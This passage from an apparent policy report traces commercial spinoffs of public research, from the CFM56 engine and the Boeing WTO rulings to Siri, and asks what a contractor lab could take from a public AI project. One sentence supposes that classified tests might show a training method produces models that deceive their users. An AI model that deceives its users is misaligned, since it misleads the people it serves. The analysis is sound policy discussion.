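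Flanigan doubted that anyone would pay for an all-American engine. Development would cost about $350 million. Neither GE nor its competitor Pratt & Whitney wanted to spend that much alone, and Congress seemed unlikely to help. If GE could not work with Snecma, European companies might build an engine together without an American partner. He acknowledged that the deal would make Snecma a stronger competitor in the long run.

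GE and the Pentagon also disagreed about money. The government had spent about $100 million on the parts of the B-1 core that GE wanted to use, and GE's existing contract let it recover $45 million to $50 million of this from foreign sales. GE offered a royalty of $20,000 per engine, which it expected to bring in about $80 million. That implies sales of about 4,000 engines. The Pentagon wanted $100 million, half of it before GE sold anything. It argued for a higher payment because GE would export the core three years earlier than the Pentagon normally allowed. But officials could not legally give a low royalty as their reason for refusing a license, and GE already had a valid contract.

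Nixon chose GE's compromise. Its main conditions were:

- GE would not export the core until late 1974.
- GE would be in charge of fitting the core and the French parts together, and the most sensitive tests would take place in the United States.
- GE would pay the royalty of $20,000 per engine.
- France would sign an agreement to protect the technology.
- France would also agree not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft.

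GE made the core in the United States and supplied it to the joint venture, so Snecma could help build and sell the engine without learning how to make its most sensitive part. The first complete engine ran at GE's plant in Evendale, Ohio, on June 20, 1974.

It is less clear how much GE ultimately paid. GE Aerospace says GE promised a royalty of $20,000 per engine "for several years". The $80 million that GAO found in dispute in 1986 matches the total GE had expected to pay, so it is probably a forecast.

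The partners had no airline orders for the engine until 1979, and it entered service in 1982 on refitted Douglas DC-8s. The Air Force also chose the engine, itself a spinoff from another military aircraft, to replace the old engines on its KC-135 tankers.

The refusal delayed GE and Snecma by about a year, and it got the government better protection for the core, a promise on tariffs, and a royalty on domestic as well as foreign sales. That looks like a good result in hindsight, but it could easily have gone wrong. A permanent refusal would have protected a bomber engine that was years from entering service, and might have left the airliner market to Pratt & Whitney or a European group.

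### Military chips on separate production lines

In the CFM56 case, GE at least knew what the government would allow. Uncertainty about export controls can lead contractors to keep military and commercial work separate even when the government hasn't refused them a license.

The Pentagon began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) program in 1980 because commercial chips no longer met its needs for tasks such as processing radar signals. It spent about $1 billion on the program over the decade. The main contractors in the first full phase were Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW and Westinghouse. Several of them also made commercial electronics and could have used the same production methods for military and commercial products.

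The government placed Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) technology under export controls. If a company used a VHSIC process to make ordinary commercial chips, it might need a license to sell them abroad or to let foreign engineers work on them. American chip makers depended on foreign sales, so they kept their VHSIC lines separate from their commercial ones. The military then had to pay for small production runs, and the companies' commercial lines gained little from the VHSIC work.

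Export controls were only one reason for this. Military chips also had to survive radiation and extreme temperatures, and the Pentagon's accounting rules already encouraged separate divisions, so it is hard to say how much commercial innovation the controls prevented. They may have delayed Soviet access to particular designs, but commercial chips were improving so quickly that any lead from VHSIC was unlikely to last.

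The program's most successful spinoff was VHDL, a language engineers use to describe what a chip should do before anyone builds it. The Pentagon wanted it so that contractors could understand and replace one another's designs. It became a public engineering standard in 1987, and commercial chip designers around the world adopted it.

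## The WTO dispute over Boeing's research contracts

Foreign competitors may object that taxpayers helped develop a spinoff, even when the contractor's own government allows its sale. In 2005, the biggest dispute of this kind reached the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers international trade agreements. Europe complained that NASA and the Pentagon had paid for technology in Boeing's 787 airliner.

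The European Union won much of this argument in 2012, but the tariffs it eventually imposed on American goods were based on a state tax break, not on the research contracts.

### Launch aid and the 1992 agreement

European governments have helped pay for the development of most Airbus airliners through "launch aid", loans that cover part of the cost of a new model and are repaid from its sales. If the model sells badly, the government may not get all its money back. American officials called this a subsidy. European officials replied that American manufacturers got similar help through defense and space contracts, a complaint that dated back to Boeing's use of the same tooling for its tanker and the 707.

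The European Commission hired the Washington law firm Arnold & Porter to estimate the value of the American support. The firm's 1991 report, *U.S. Government Support of the U.S. Commercial Aircraft Industry*, put the total at roughly $18 billion to $22 billion over fifteen years, mostly from Pentagon and NASA research. The US government published a reply in March 1992. Europe was still using that reply as evidence decades later, according to the list of exhibits in the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft* (2019).

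Arnold & Porter was working for one side. Its task was difficult regardless, because spending on research is a poor measure of how much an airliner benefits from it. If the Pentagon spends $1 billion on a bomber's wing and Boeing learns something that would have cost it $50 million to find out alone, the help is worth $50 million.

In July 1992 the two sides agreed to limits. Direct support such as launch aid could cover up to 33 percent of the cost of developing a new airliner. Indirect support, which mainly meant government research, could be worth up to 3 percent of the annual sales of a country's airliner industry, or 4 percent of any one company's sales. A company that sold $20 billion of airliners in a year could receive up to $800 million in indirect support. The agreement counted research only if it led to an identifiable reduction in the cost of an airliner, so the limit was hard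 to enforce.

A few weeks earlier, the Pentagon had stopped charging contractors a fee on civilian spinoffs. The fee would have offset some of the indirect support that the United States then promised to limit.

By 2004 Airbus was delivering more airliners than Boeing, and the United States saw less reason to tolerate launch aid. It withdrew from the agreement and filed a WTO complaint against the European support on October 6, 2004. Europe responded with its own complaints. The main one, known by its case number, DS353, was filed on June 27, 2005.

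### The four parts of the subsidy test

WTO rules allow most subsidies as long as they do not harm other members. To win a case like DS353, the government that complains has to establish four things:

1. A government made a financial contribution, such as a grant, a loan, a tax break or the use of its laboratories.
2. The contribution gave the company a benefit, meaning better terms than it could have obtained on the market.
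3. The subsidy was specific to certain companies or industries.
4. It harmed another member, for example by costing that member's companies sales or forcing them to cut prices.

Suppose a government pays a manufacturer $100 million to develop a composite wing and lets it sell the wing to airlines. The payment is a financial contribution. If the results are worth only $70 million to the government for its own aircraft, a private customer in its position would have paid that amount, or asked for a share of the airline sales to make up the difference. The manufacturer has therefore received a benefit of $30 million.

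The payment is specific if only aircraft companies could apply for it, but probably not if the same terms were open to every industry. Finally, a foreign competitor must have lost business because of the wing. If the manufacturer would have developed the same wing by the same date with its own money, the payment made it richer but did not harm the competitor.

A losing government can either withdraw the subsidy or remove its harmful effects. It does not have to recover the money it has already paid. If it does neither by the deadline, the WTO can authorize the other side to impose "countermeasures", which are usually tariffs.

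### What Europe claimed and how the United States replied

Europe claimed that Boeing had received $19.1 billion in subsidies between 1989 and 2006. It attributed $10.4 billion of this to NASA research and about $2.4 billion to Pentagon research with both military and civilian uses. The rest included federal and state tax breaks.

In its complaint about research, Europe objected to the payments themselves, to Boeing's free use of government laboratories and wind tunnels, and to the rule that lets contractors keep their patents. It also objected that the agencies reimbursed part of the cost of Boeing's independent research and development (IRAD). Europe argued that if some of that research helped Boeing's airliners, the agencies were paying for civilian development they hadn't requested.

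The United States replied that the agencies were buying research for their own use. The Pentagon needed better weapons, and NASA needed knowledge about flight, much of which it published. The United States argued that paying a company for a service is not a subsidy unless the price is too high. On IRAD, it similarly argued that overhead is part of the cost of any contract and that the accounting rules keep research for airliners out of the overhead on weapons.

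Europe's IRAD claim failed. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the WTO, reproduces the 2011 panel's list of the research subsidies that harmed Airbus. The list includes payments and access to facilities under particular NASA and Pentagon programs, but not IRAD. Boeing's airliners may still have gained from IRAD, but the benefit would be hard to trace. A panel would have to know which of a company's many internal projects had helped an airliner and how much of each project the agencies had repaid.

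### Which research contracts counted as subsidies

A panel of three experts heard the case and reported in March 2011. It found specific subsidies of $5.3 billion between 1989 and 2006 (Mondaq, 2011), a little over a quarter of what Europe had claimed. NASA research made up about $2.6 billion of this. The panel decided that some Pentagon research was also a subsidy but did not settle on an exact figure.

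To decide which contracts were subsidies, the panel asked who the research was mainly for. It thought the rules did not cover a government's purchase of services, including research that an agency bought for itself. But if the work was mainly for Boeing's benefit, the agency was not really buying a service, and the payment could be a subsidy.

The Pentagon's ordinary procurement contracts passed this test because the military wanted the weapons, but the Pentagon's "assistance instruments" did not. Agencies use these instruments, which include cooperative agreements, to support a company's research, and the company often shares the cost. The panel found subsidies in the assistance instruments under 23 Pentagon programs.

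Most of NASA's research was also done under procurement contracts, but the panel did not treat that label as decisive. NASA does not operate an airline, and some of its programs were explicitly meant to help American manufacturers compete. It had also withheld some results from foreign companies for several years, which weakened the argument that it was working for the general public. The panel found subsidies under eight NASA programs, including one to develop composite structures.

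Both sides appealed. In March 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body, which then had the final word on points of law, reached much the same result for different reasons. It compared the NASA contracts and the Pentagon's assistance instruments to a joint venture. The agencies contributed money, facilities and staff, Boeing contributed its own staff and facilities, and they shared the results, which they did not know in advance. An agency that puts money into such a project is more like an investor than a customer, so the Appellate Body treated the payments as financial contributions. It did not decide whether the rules cover purchases of services.

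The rulings on the main research measures came out as follows:

| Measure | Panel, 2011 | Appellate Body, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASA research contracts | Subsidy of about $2.6 billion | Subsidy |
| Pentagon assistance instruments | Subsidy, no exact amount | Subsidy |
| Pentagon procurement contracts | Purchase of services, so not a subsidy | No ruling |
| Patent rights, taken alone | Not specific to Boeing's industry | Not specific |

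The Appellate Body's comparison seems more realistic than the panel's test, since a research project can easily be useful to both partners. But it also makes the outcome harder to predict, because many defense contracts combine a purchase with a joint effort. A contracting officer in 1995 could hardly have known which of the two a trade lawyer would call the contract in 2012.

### How patent rights affected the ruling

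Europe argued that letting contractors own their inventions was a subsidy in itself. The panel rejected the claim because the policy applies to research contractors in every industry, so it is not specific to aircraft companies. The Appellate Body criticized part of the panel's reasoning but also rejected the claim.

Although the general patent rule was in effect not a subsidy, it hurt the American case. It helped to show that Boeing had received a benefit, which made a payment to the company more likely to count as a subsidy. A private company that pays for most of a joint project would normally want some of the commercial returns, but NASA and the Pentagon had paid for research, lent their facilities, and left Boeing with the right to use the results in airliners.

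The economist Neven and the legal scholar Sykes criticize both rulings in *United States – Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*. They think the important question is whether the money, facilities, staff and patent rights Boeing received were together worth more than the services it gave in return. They regard the long argument over whether the contracts were purchases or joint ventures as a distraction.

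Their approach makes more economic sense. If an agency gives a contractor the commercial rights but pays less for the work, the contractor may be no better off than it would be with full payment and no rights. In the wing example, if the manufacturer expects the airline rights to be worth $30 million, it should be willing to do the work for $70 million. Competition for the contract might bring the price down in this way. But no one knows what the rights are worth when the research begins, and only one or two companies may be able to do the research.

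In a later submission, published by the US Trade Representative (USTR), the United States made the related argument that a panel reviewing newer contracts had judged the benefit by the patent terms alone and ignored the other terms, including how much the agencies had paid.

### From NASA research to lost Airbus sales

Boeing launched the 787 in April 2004 and promised the first deliveries for 2008. Composite materials make up about half of its structure by weight, far more than in earlier airliners, and it burns less fuel than the Airbus A330. Airbus lost orders from Qantas, Ethiopian Airlines, Icelandair, Kenya Airways and other airlines to the 787.

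To connect these losses to NASA and the Pentagon, Europe had to show that Boeing could not have offered the same aircraft at the same time without the research. The panel agreed, concluding that the subsidies had given Boeing a head start on key technologies, and that this had caused Airbus to lose significant sales and held down its prices. The Appellate Body upheld most of this. According to the European account in TravelDailyNews' *WTO confirms Boeing received billions in illegal subsidies from United States*, the panel emphasized that the agencies had reduced the risk of Boeing's research, and that the work was aimed at Boeing's aircraft rather than general research.

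The United States considered the sums too small to have had such an effect. NASA's $2.6 billion, spread over 18 years, comes to about $144 million a year, while a new airliner costs well over $10 billion to develop. But this comparison understates the importance of early research. A company may be unwilling to build a fuselage from an unfamiliar material until someone has built and broken large test sections, so the results of $100 million in tests can determine whether it commits $10 billion to the aircraft.

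The finding is weaker on timing. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to develop composites and could have spent more of its own money on them, so the research might have brought the 787 forward by one year or by six. When the two sides argued over the technology again in 2013, Boeing's engineers submitted a statement, Airbus's engineers answered it, and Boeing's replied. These engineers probably understood the technology best, but they all worked for Boeing or Airbus.

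Military research may have contributed more to Boeing's commercial aircraft than the WTO's rulings reflect. Europe's exhibits included a 2006 *Seattle Times* article, "How B-2 data wound up in 787 program". The B-2 is a stealth bomber with a largely composite structure, and Boeing built major parts of it. Such work would normally be done under a Pentagon procurement contract, and the WTO never found those contracts to be subsidies. A contract's legal category is therefore a poor guide to how much a commercial product gained from it.

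The case also allows a comparison between Boeing and a rival, Airbus, that had no access to the NASA programs. The history of the 707 does not allow this comparison, because Boeing's American competitors in the 1950s had military contracts of their own. The rulings are reasonable evidence that public research can give a company an advantage over a foreign rival, though lawyers chose most of the evidence and much of it is confidential.

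### Why the research led to no tariffs

The United States had until September 2012 to comply, and it said it had complied. Europe disagreed and asked for a new panel, which did not report until June 2017. According to Third World Network, Europe wanted the panel to find that the subsidies had continued through NASA, the Pentagon, tax breaks and a Federal Aviation Administration program on noise and emissions.

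The 2017 panel found that some of the newer research agreements still gave Boeing a benefit, but did not find that they were harming Airbus. It also decided that the older research was no longer harming Airbus. The original ruling had rested on the finding that Boeing could not have launched the 787 in 2004 without the subsidies. By the end of 2012, Boeing would have had more than eight additional years to develop the same technology itself.

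Europe argued on appeal that this ignored deliveries. If Boeing had launched the aircraft several years later, it would also have delivered the first ones later, and Airbus might have won orders from airlines that did not want to wait. The argument is sound in principle, but it did not lead to a finding that the research was still harming Airbus.

The 2017 panel also rejected Europe's renewed claim about the Pentagon's procurement contracts. In 2019 the Appellate Body examined whether Boeing and the Pentagon had pooled their efforts and shared the rewards. It faulted the panel's analysis but did not find that the contracts were subsidies. Hillman and Reynolds (2021) give two reasons why this part of the case took so long. The WTO treated the choice between a purchase and a joint venture as "black or white", although the contracts had features of both, and it was hard to show how an airliner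 had benefited from military research.

In the end, the only remaining basis for countermeasures was a cut in Washington State's business tax for aircraft manufacturers, worth roughly $100 million a year to Boeing. The state repealed the tax cut in March 2020, but a WTO arbitrator still had to decide how much harm it had done. In October 2020 the arbitrator allowed Europe to impose countermeasures on just under $4 billion of trade a year, less than half the $8.6 billion it had asked for.

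The award was about forty times as large as the tax break because the arbitrator measured the harm to Airbus rather than the gain to Boeing. Airlines choose between two very similar aircraft, so a small difference in price can determine which company wins an order worth billions.

By then the American case against launch aid had produced a larger award. The WTO found that Airbus had received launch aid loans on better than market terms and that Boeing had lost sales as a result. In October 2019 it let the United States impose countermeasures on about $7.5 billion of European goods a year. Together, the two awards covered $11.5 billion of trade, much of it in products unrelated to aircraft, such as wine, cheese and tobacco. Businesses had paid more than $3.3 billion in duties by the time the two sides agreed to a truce, according to Rappler (2021).

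### The 2021 truce and what happened when it ran out

The United States and the European Union suspended the tariffs for four months in March 2021 and then, on June 15, for five years. In the framework announced by USTR (2021), both sides said they intended to:

- finance airliner development only on market terms;
- fund research through an open and transparent process, and make the results widely available if the government had paid for all of it;
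- avoid research funding and tax breaks for their own manufacturers that would harm the other side.

The promise about research results would have been a significant change if either side had applied it strictly, because Airbus as well as Boeing could have used the results of research fully funded by NASA. But the promise applied only "to the extent permitted by law", which left room for patents, export controls and secrecy. It also did not cover research that a company had partly funded.

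The five years ended on July 10, 2026. Four days earlier, the European Union had adopted a regulation that keeps its tariffs suspended indefinitely from July 11. The European Commission explains in *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish text of the regulation, that the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs and that the facts of the dispute had changed little. The Commission can review the suspension if trade relations change. Britain, which had made a separate truce with the United States in 2021, announced in *Notice on the cooperative framework for Large Civil Aircraft* (2026) that its arrangements would also continue.

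Washington did not officially announce an extension, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that both sides had in effect set the dispute aside for the time being. On July 9 President Trump also decided against new tariffs on commercial aircraft after a separate investigation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. holds off new tariffs on commercial aircraft imports* (2026).

A new dispute had already started. On June 29 the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced a €3 billion loan package for Airbus, the bank's largest corporate loan ever. Air Freight News' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus* reports that Boeing asked the US government to find out the terms. Boeing pointed out that the loan supports Airbus's investments through 2030, when Airbus plans to begin developing a new airliner. The bank replied that this was "a normal loan, carrying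 interest".

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained on October 26 that his office still had no details of the loan. The EU answered the next day that the loan was fully in line with the 2021 agreement. A spokesperson said it was for research across civil aviation, defense and security and was "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program" (Naharnet, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*, 2026). Europe was defending research money on much the same grounds as the United States had in DS353.

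Neither side had reimposed tariffs by late October. But Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, warns that the argument could also endanger the broader trade deal the two sides made in 2025. Whether the loan breaks the truce depends mostly on its interest rate and other terms. If a private bank would have lent Airbus as much on the same terms, Airbus has received no benefit.

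### What the rulings mean for other governments

Letting a contractor sell the results of public research is not automatically a subsidy. A government is least open to challenge when it buys something it needs for itself, at a price that takes account of what the contractor can earn elsewhere. A program meant to improve a company's commercial products is much easier to challenge, and the challenge to NASA's program succeeded even though the agreement was called a procurement contract.

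General rules are also safer from challenge than special ones. The American patent policy survived because it covers every industry. A government that negotiated unusually generous commercial rights for one contractor could not use the same defense.

Another protection is to charge for the commercial rights. General Electric paid the US government a royalty of $20,000 on each CFM56 engine as a return on the bomber research behind it. A royalty would not have to recover everything the government spent, only what a private investor would have asked for. By this standard, the recoupment fees that the Pentagon dropped in 1992 would have had some value as a legal defense. The government can also publish the results or license them to foreign companies, which removes much of the contractor's advantage, but this is rarely possible for military technology.

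Until the end of 1999, WTO rules protected some government aid for industrial research from complaints, though not aid for civil aircraft. Since that exemption expired, research aid to any industry has had to pass the same test as other support.

The threat of a WTO case may not discourage a government much. Boeing launched the 787 in 2004, and the final ruling on its research subsidies came in 2019. Boeing did not have to repay anything, and it kept the technology and the customers. If an early lead is very valuable, a government could rationally accept the risk of losing such a case fifteen years later. Enforcement has also weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost the ability to hear new appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

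The WTO's subsidy agreement covers only goods. Europe could use it against the 787 because an airliner is a good. If a contractor used public research to develop a computer service and sold access to it abroad, a foreign competitor's government could not bring the same case. That government could still restrict the service in its own market or subsidize a competitor.

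## What a contractor lab could carry out of an AI project

A contractor lab, meaning a private AI company working for a public project under contract, could sell a product that draws heavily on the project without outsiders being able to tell. By contrast, anyone could measure the 707 and the KC-135 and see how much they differed.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. The lab trains the model by using computers to adjust these numbers repeatedly so that it gets better at predicting text or solving problems. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary disk drive.

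The weights are only one of seven things that could leave a project:

| What leaves | Closest counterpart in aircraft or computers | Trace it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | A finished aircraft and the tools to make more | A very large file transfer, then a similar model on sale |
| Training methods | IBM's techniques for making core memory | Little outside the lab's own code |
| Data | Wind tunnel measurements | Records of what the lab trained on |
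| Evaluation results | Flight test reports | The reports, but nothing if staff just remember the lesson |
| Staff knowledge | What Boeing's designers learned from the B-47 | None |
| Access to computing power | Boeing's use of the government plant at Renton | Usage logs and electricity bills |
| Outputs used to train another model | No close counterpart | Logs of questions and answers, if someone keeps them |

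A lab can copy a model's weights for almost nothing, whereas Boeing still had to build every 707. Methods and knowledge are even easier to move. If a project spends $50 million on a training run that fails, the lab's staff learn not to try that approach on a commercial model, even if they take no documents from the project.

The last item in the table is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A lab could ask the project's model a million hard questions, save the answers with their reasoning, and train its own model until it gives similar answers. The lab's model would gain some of the project model's ability, even though the project's weights never left the building. A model is harder to protect than the core of the CFM56 engine, because anyone who can ask it enough questions can train another model on the answers.

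Labs already guard against this in their own contracts. OpenAI's terms for federal customers let the customer own all outputs. An earlier version of the terms also restricts which models a customer may build from those outputs.

### How a Pentagon assistant led to Siri

The clearest AI precedent is Siri, Apple's voice assistant. In 2003 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) hired SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, to develop an assistant that could learn from its user. The first phase of the five-year contract was worth $22 million, according to DARPA (2003), which expected the technology to be valuable to business as well as the military. SRI named the project CALO, after a Latin word for a soldier's assistant, and hired 20 other institutions as subcontractors, including MIT, Stanford and part of Boeing.

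The usual figure for the total public cost is $150 million. HuffPost gives it for CALO alone, but SRI's *Artificial intelligence* seems to apply it to DARPA's whole program, which also paid Carnegie Mellon University $7 million for the first phase of a similar assistant. If DARPA split the later money in the same proportion as the first phase's, CALO cost about $114 million.

CALO was meant to help commanders manage information, but DARPA asked for an office assistant because all the researchers knew how offices worked. If someone dropped out of a meeting, CALO could decide whether to postpone it, find another room and send new invitations. It was still too rough to install in real offices.

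SRI was also running a separate study called Vanguard for companies such as Motorola and Deutsche Telekom. According to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), the study began because people were using few data services on their phones, and SRI's researchers thought the services were too hard to use. Vanguard produced an assistant that was simpler than CALO but more practical. Dag Kittlaus, a manager at Motorola, tried and failed to get his company to adopt it, then moved to SRI in 2007. There he and Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, planned a company that would combine the two projects.

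SRI could license CALO's software because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets nonprofits own what they invent with federal money. It licensed key parts of the software to the new company, Siri, and received a stake in it. Norman Winarsky, who ran SRI's ventures, told Xconomy that the license covered only a small part of the intellectual property from CALO, and that SRI was preparing another spinoff from the rest. Cheyer and other CALO engineers went to work on Siri.

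Siri raised $24 million from investors and released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company less than three months later for a reported $150 million to $250 million, and all 24 employees moved to Apple. The patent rules gave the government no share of the price.

Xconomy's reporter suggested that taxpayers had paid a lot for something Apple now owned. Winarsky replied that consumers would pay for further development that might otherwise have cost the government billions, and that everyone would be able to use the result. Apple did pay for Siri's further development, but not everyone could use the result, because Apple canceled a deal with Verizon that would have put Siri on Android phones. It also disconnected most of the 42 web services the original app could use.

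DARPA (2021) fairly takes credit for the technologies behind Siri and similar assistants, but the app also depended on things CALO did not supply. According to Xconomy, the team planned to have users type their requests, and changed its mind when speech recognition from outside companies became good enough. The app also needed the faster iPhone that Apple released in 2009. Success on this scale is unusual even at SRI, which started more than 2,000 projects a year and turned three or four of them into companies.

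Siri took software and people from a public project. Both transfers are on record because SRI did not sell consumer products, so it had to write a license, set up a company and find investors. Apple's purchase of the company then established its price. A contractor lab that already sells its own models would need none of these steps. It could, without signing anything, move engineers and code from the project to its next commercial model.

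### What current agreements say about commercial use

So far, AI has mostly moved from commercial companies into the military, as spin-on. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for military use. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasts this with custom military research, since the money was for "widely available, widely applicable commercial tech". In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and four other companies to use their products in classified work (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, 2026).

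The money may also be much less than the ceilings suggest. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a contract database entry, lists the potential value of OpenAI's 2025 award as just under $2 million. That is too little to give a company that spends billions on computing a reason to build a different model.

The labs do gain information from military work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain. All four companies may receive military test datasets and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The Pentagon also hoped for "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for tasks such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. If intelligence analysts find that a model loses track of long documents, for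 example, the company can also fix the problem for its commercial customers. Under an amendment from February 2026, OpenAI's engineers can work inside military commands, where they will learn things that aren't in any dataset.

The Intercept does not report any clause about whether the companies may use the results commercially, but there could be one, because the government redacted much of the material. Anthropic and the Pentagon quarreled publicly over how the military could use the model under a follow-up deal, a dispute that had little to do with what Anthropic could sell.

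The missing terms matter more because the agreements are "other transactions", a type of contract outside the usual purchasing rules. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a lawyer's analysis of the Pentagon's AI contracts, Trope (2026) points out that such agreements do not have to contain any of the standard clauses. The usual split of patent rights therefore applies only if both sides agree to it.

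In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programs. The passages Trope quotes mostly concern the government's needs, especially the ability to retrain a model without depending on the company that made it. The guidance also aims to protect technology that companies developed with their own money. But one of its listed objectives is to let "non-Government partners" modify a system. Such a partner could be a competitor, so a lab that brings a commercial model to the Pentagon has reason to worry about what might pass to its rivals.

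The government can also end up with rights it cannot use. According to a DoD brochure, the Pentagon's standard clauses do not require a contractor to deliver any software or data, so each contract has to include its own delivery requirements. If a lab keeps a model on its own servers and sells only access, the government may have broad rights to weights it has never received. According to Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, training datasets can count as technical data rather than software, which can give the government wider rights to use them.

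The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is closer to a public AI project than the Pentagon's prototype awards are. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to train scientific AI models on the government's research data, using national laboratory supercomputers and commercial cloud services. Private companies can take part and might gain access to data and computing power that they could not easily buy, access that the Pentagon's awards mostly do not offer.

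The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) leaves the commercial terms to the energy secretary, who must set policies for "ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of what the Mission produces and draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models. The order sets deadlines for listing the government's computers, choosing research problems and demonstrating a first working system, but not for these policies. The secretary must also report every year on any commercialization.

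The Energy Department's default patent terms may be less generous to contractors than the Pentagon's, since the government normally takes title to what large companies invent for the department. But that rule covers only patentable inventions, and a lab would mostly want data, computing time and experience from Genesis.

### Charging for what two models have in common

The Pentagon used to charge a fee on spinoffs based on how much the product had in common with the military item. For a helicopter, officials could estimate this by comparing parts. To charge the same way for a model derived from an AI project, they would first have to decide what counts as a part of a model.

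The easiest case is fine-tuning, in which a lab trains a finished model a little more for a particular use. One common method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. If a lab adds 1 billion weights to a project model with 100 billion, about 99 percent of the product's weights come from the project, and under the old rule the lab would owe the full fee.

This measure fails if the lab instead adjusts all the existing weights. Nearly every number then changes, perhaps from 0.5000 to 0.5003, so a count of identical weights would find almost none, although the two models are nearly the same. Officials could measure the size of the changes instead, but a lab that wanted to avoid the fee could get around that too. The units inside each layer of a model can go in any order, as long as their connections move with them. A lab could shuffle them and get a model that behaves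 exactly as before, with most of the weights in different places. Officials would need an expert, who could probably undo the shuffle given both sets of weights.

It would be better to base the fee on the computing that went into the weights than on the weights themselves. Suppose the project spent $90 million on computing for its model, and the lab spent another $30 million on computing to turn it into a product. The project would have supplied 75 percent of the total, so the lab would owe 75 percent of the fee. This measure is harder to game, provided the lab keeps honest records.

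The commonality test fails completely when a lab uses the project's methods to train a new model from scratch. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models made with the same methods can have entirely different weights, and none of the project's computing went into the second one. Commonality is therefore zero, whether measured by weights or by computing. Yet if the methods let the lab train a model for $300 million that would otherwise have cost $900 million, the lab has gained $600 million from the project and owes nothing.

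To charge for that, officials would have to estimate what the model would have cost without the project. The Air Force gave up a similar attempt to bill Boeing for what it had learned from the tanker. A lab would have a stronger argument against paying than Boeing did, because it would have brought years of its own methods into the project, and nobody could separate those exactly from the methods the project produced.

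Distillation falls between these cases. The new model shares no weights with the project model, but the lab trained it on a countable number of the project model's answers. If 2 million of the 10 million examples in the last stage of training came from the project, the project's share is 20 percent. That figure could greatly understate the project's contribution if those 2 million were the difficult examples.

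Unlike aircraft or sensors, an AI model also has no obvious unit to charge for. A lab can serve millions of customers from a few copies of a model, so the government would do better to ask for a share of revenue, or for a flat license fee before the model goes on sale. Either works reasonably well for a fine-tuned model, but if a model uses only methods from the project, the government would have to guess what percentage to charge.

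### What secrecy and export rules would reach

A lab can avoid secrecy orders by not applying for patents. Weights are seldom patented, and Trope notes that AI developers often keep their models as "black boxes" that customers may not inspect. Some training methods are patentable, but competitors could copy a method from its patent, and the owner could hardly prove that a rival had used it in a private data center. Even if the patent office issued a secrecy order on every AI patent application, the orders would not cover most of what a lab had learned from a project.

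Classification would restrict the lab much more. If the project's classification guide covers the weights, the lab can keep them only on approved systems, and selling them or putting them online would be a crime. Two terabytes of weights are also harder to smuggle out than a drawing. Staff can mark a single paragraph of a report as secret, but nobody can identify which weights hold a particular secret. A model trained on classified data would therefore probably have to stay classified as a whole, which would rule out a commercial version.

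Methods are hard to contain because the most valuable result of a year's work may fit in a single sentence about which problems to include late in training. Classifying that result makes it illegal to disclose, but an engineer who remembers it and moves to a commercial team may use it without noticing. Strict enforcement can also do harm. If classified tests showed that a method produces models that deceive their users, the lab's commercial staff might keep using it because no one was allowed to warn them.

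Export controls can also cover weights, and the Genesis order already requires outside partners to comply with export rules when they use its datasets, models and computers. Such controls do not stop a lab from selling to Americans, and they may not stop foreign sales either. If they cover only the transfer of weights, customers abroad could still use the model over the internet and try to distill it from its answers. The government could also restrict foreign access to the service, but the lab would then lose foreign customers, who helped make spinoffs like the 707 and the CFM56 worthwhile.

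### Checks that would have to happen inside the lab

The project could enforce some limits itself. If it owns the data center, it can meter computing time and charge for commercial use, much as Boeing paid to use the Air Force's tools. If it runs the model on its own machines, it can also log every question and look for anyone collecting answers in bulk. The logs would be less useful for catching the contractor's own staff, whose work might require asking the model millions of questions a day.

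To enforce most other limits, an inspector would have to look at the lab's commercial models. For a ban on distillation, the inspector would compare the models' training data with the project's logs. For a fee on fine-tuned models, the inspector would need to know which weights the training started from and how much computing the lab added. For a ban on using the project's methods, the inspector would have to read the code for the lab's next product, which is what the lab least wants outsiders to see.

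Existing contracts do not go that far. Defense officials may read a contractor's laboratory notebooks, but only to look for unreported inventions.

An inspection of methods would also need a record of what the lab knew when it joined the project. Without one, the lab could later claim that it had already thought of any given technique. MIT had trouble establishing when Jay Forrester thought of core memory, even though that was a single invention. A sealed copy of the lab's code from before the project would settle many such disputes at little expense, as long as the lab trusted whoever kept it.

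Inspectors cannot detect what people remember. The project could require staff to wait before moving to commercial work, or house project and commercial staff in separate buildings. Either rule would work better than an audit, but the lab might then keep its best people off the project. The inspectors would pose a similar problem, because anyone who had read the training code of several competing labs would know more than any one of those labs and would be very valuable to whichever lab hired them.

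## Whether the right to sell would keep contractor labs racing

A contractor lab that is allowed to sell what it learns on a public AI project has a reason to help the project succeed, but also a reason to release its own product before the other contractors do. People who worry about AI call this kind of competition "racing", meaning that developers speed up and accept more risk to get ahead of one another. One of the main arguments for a public project is that it would reduce racing.

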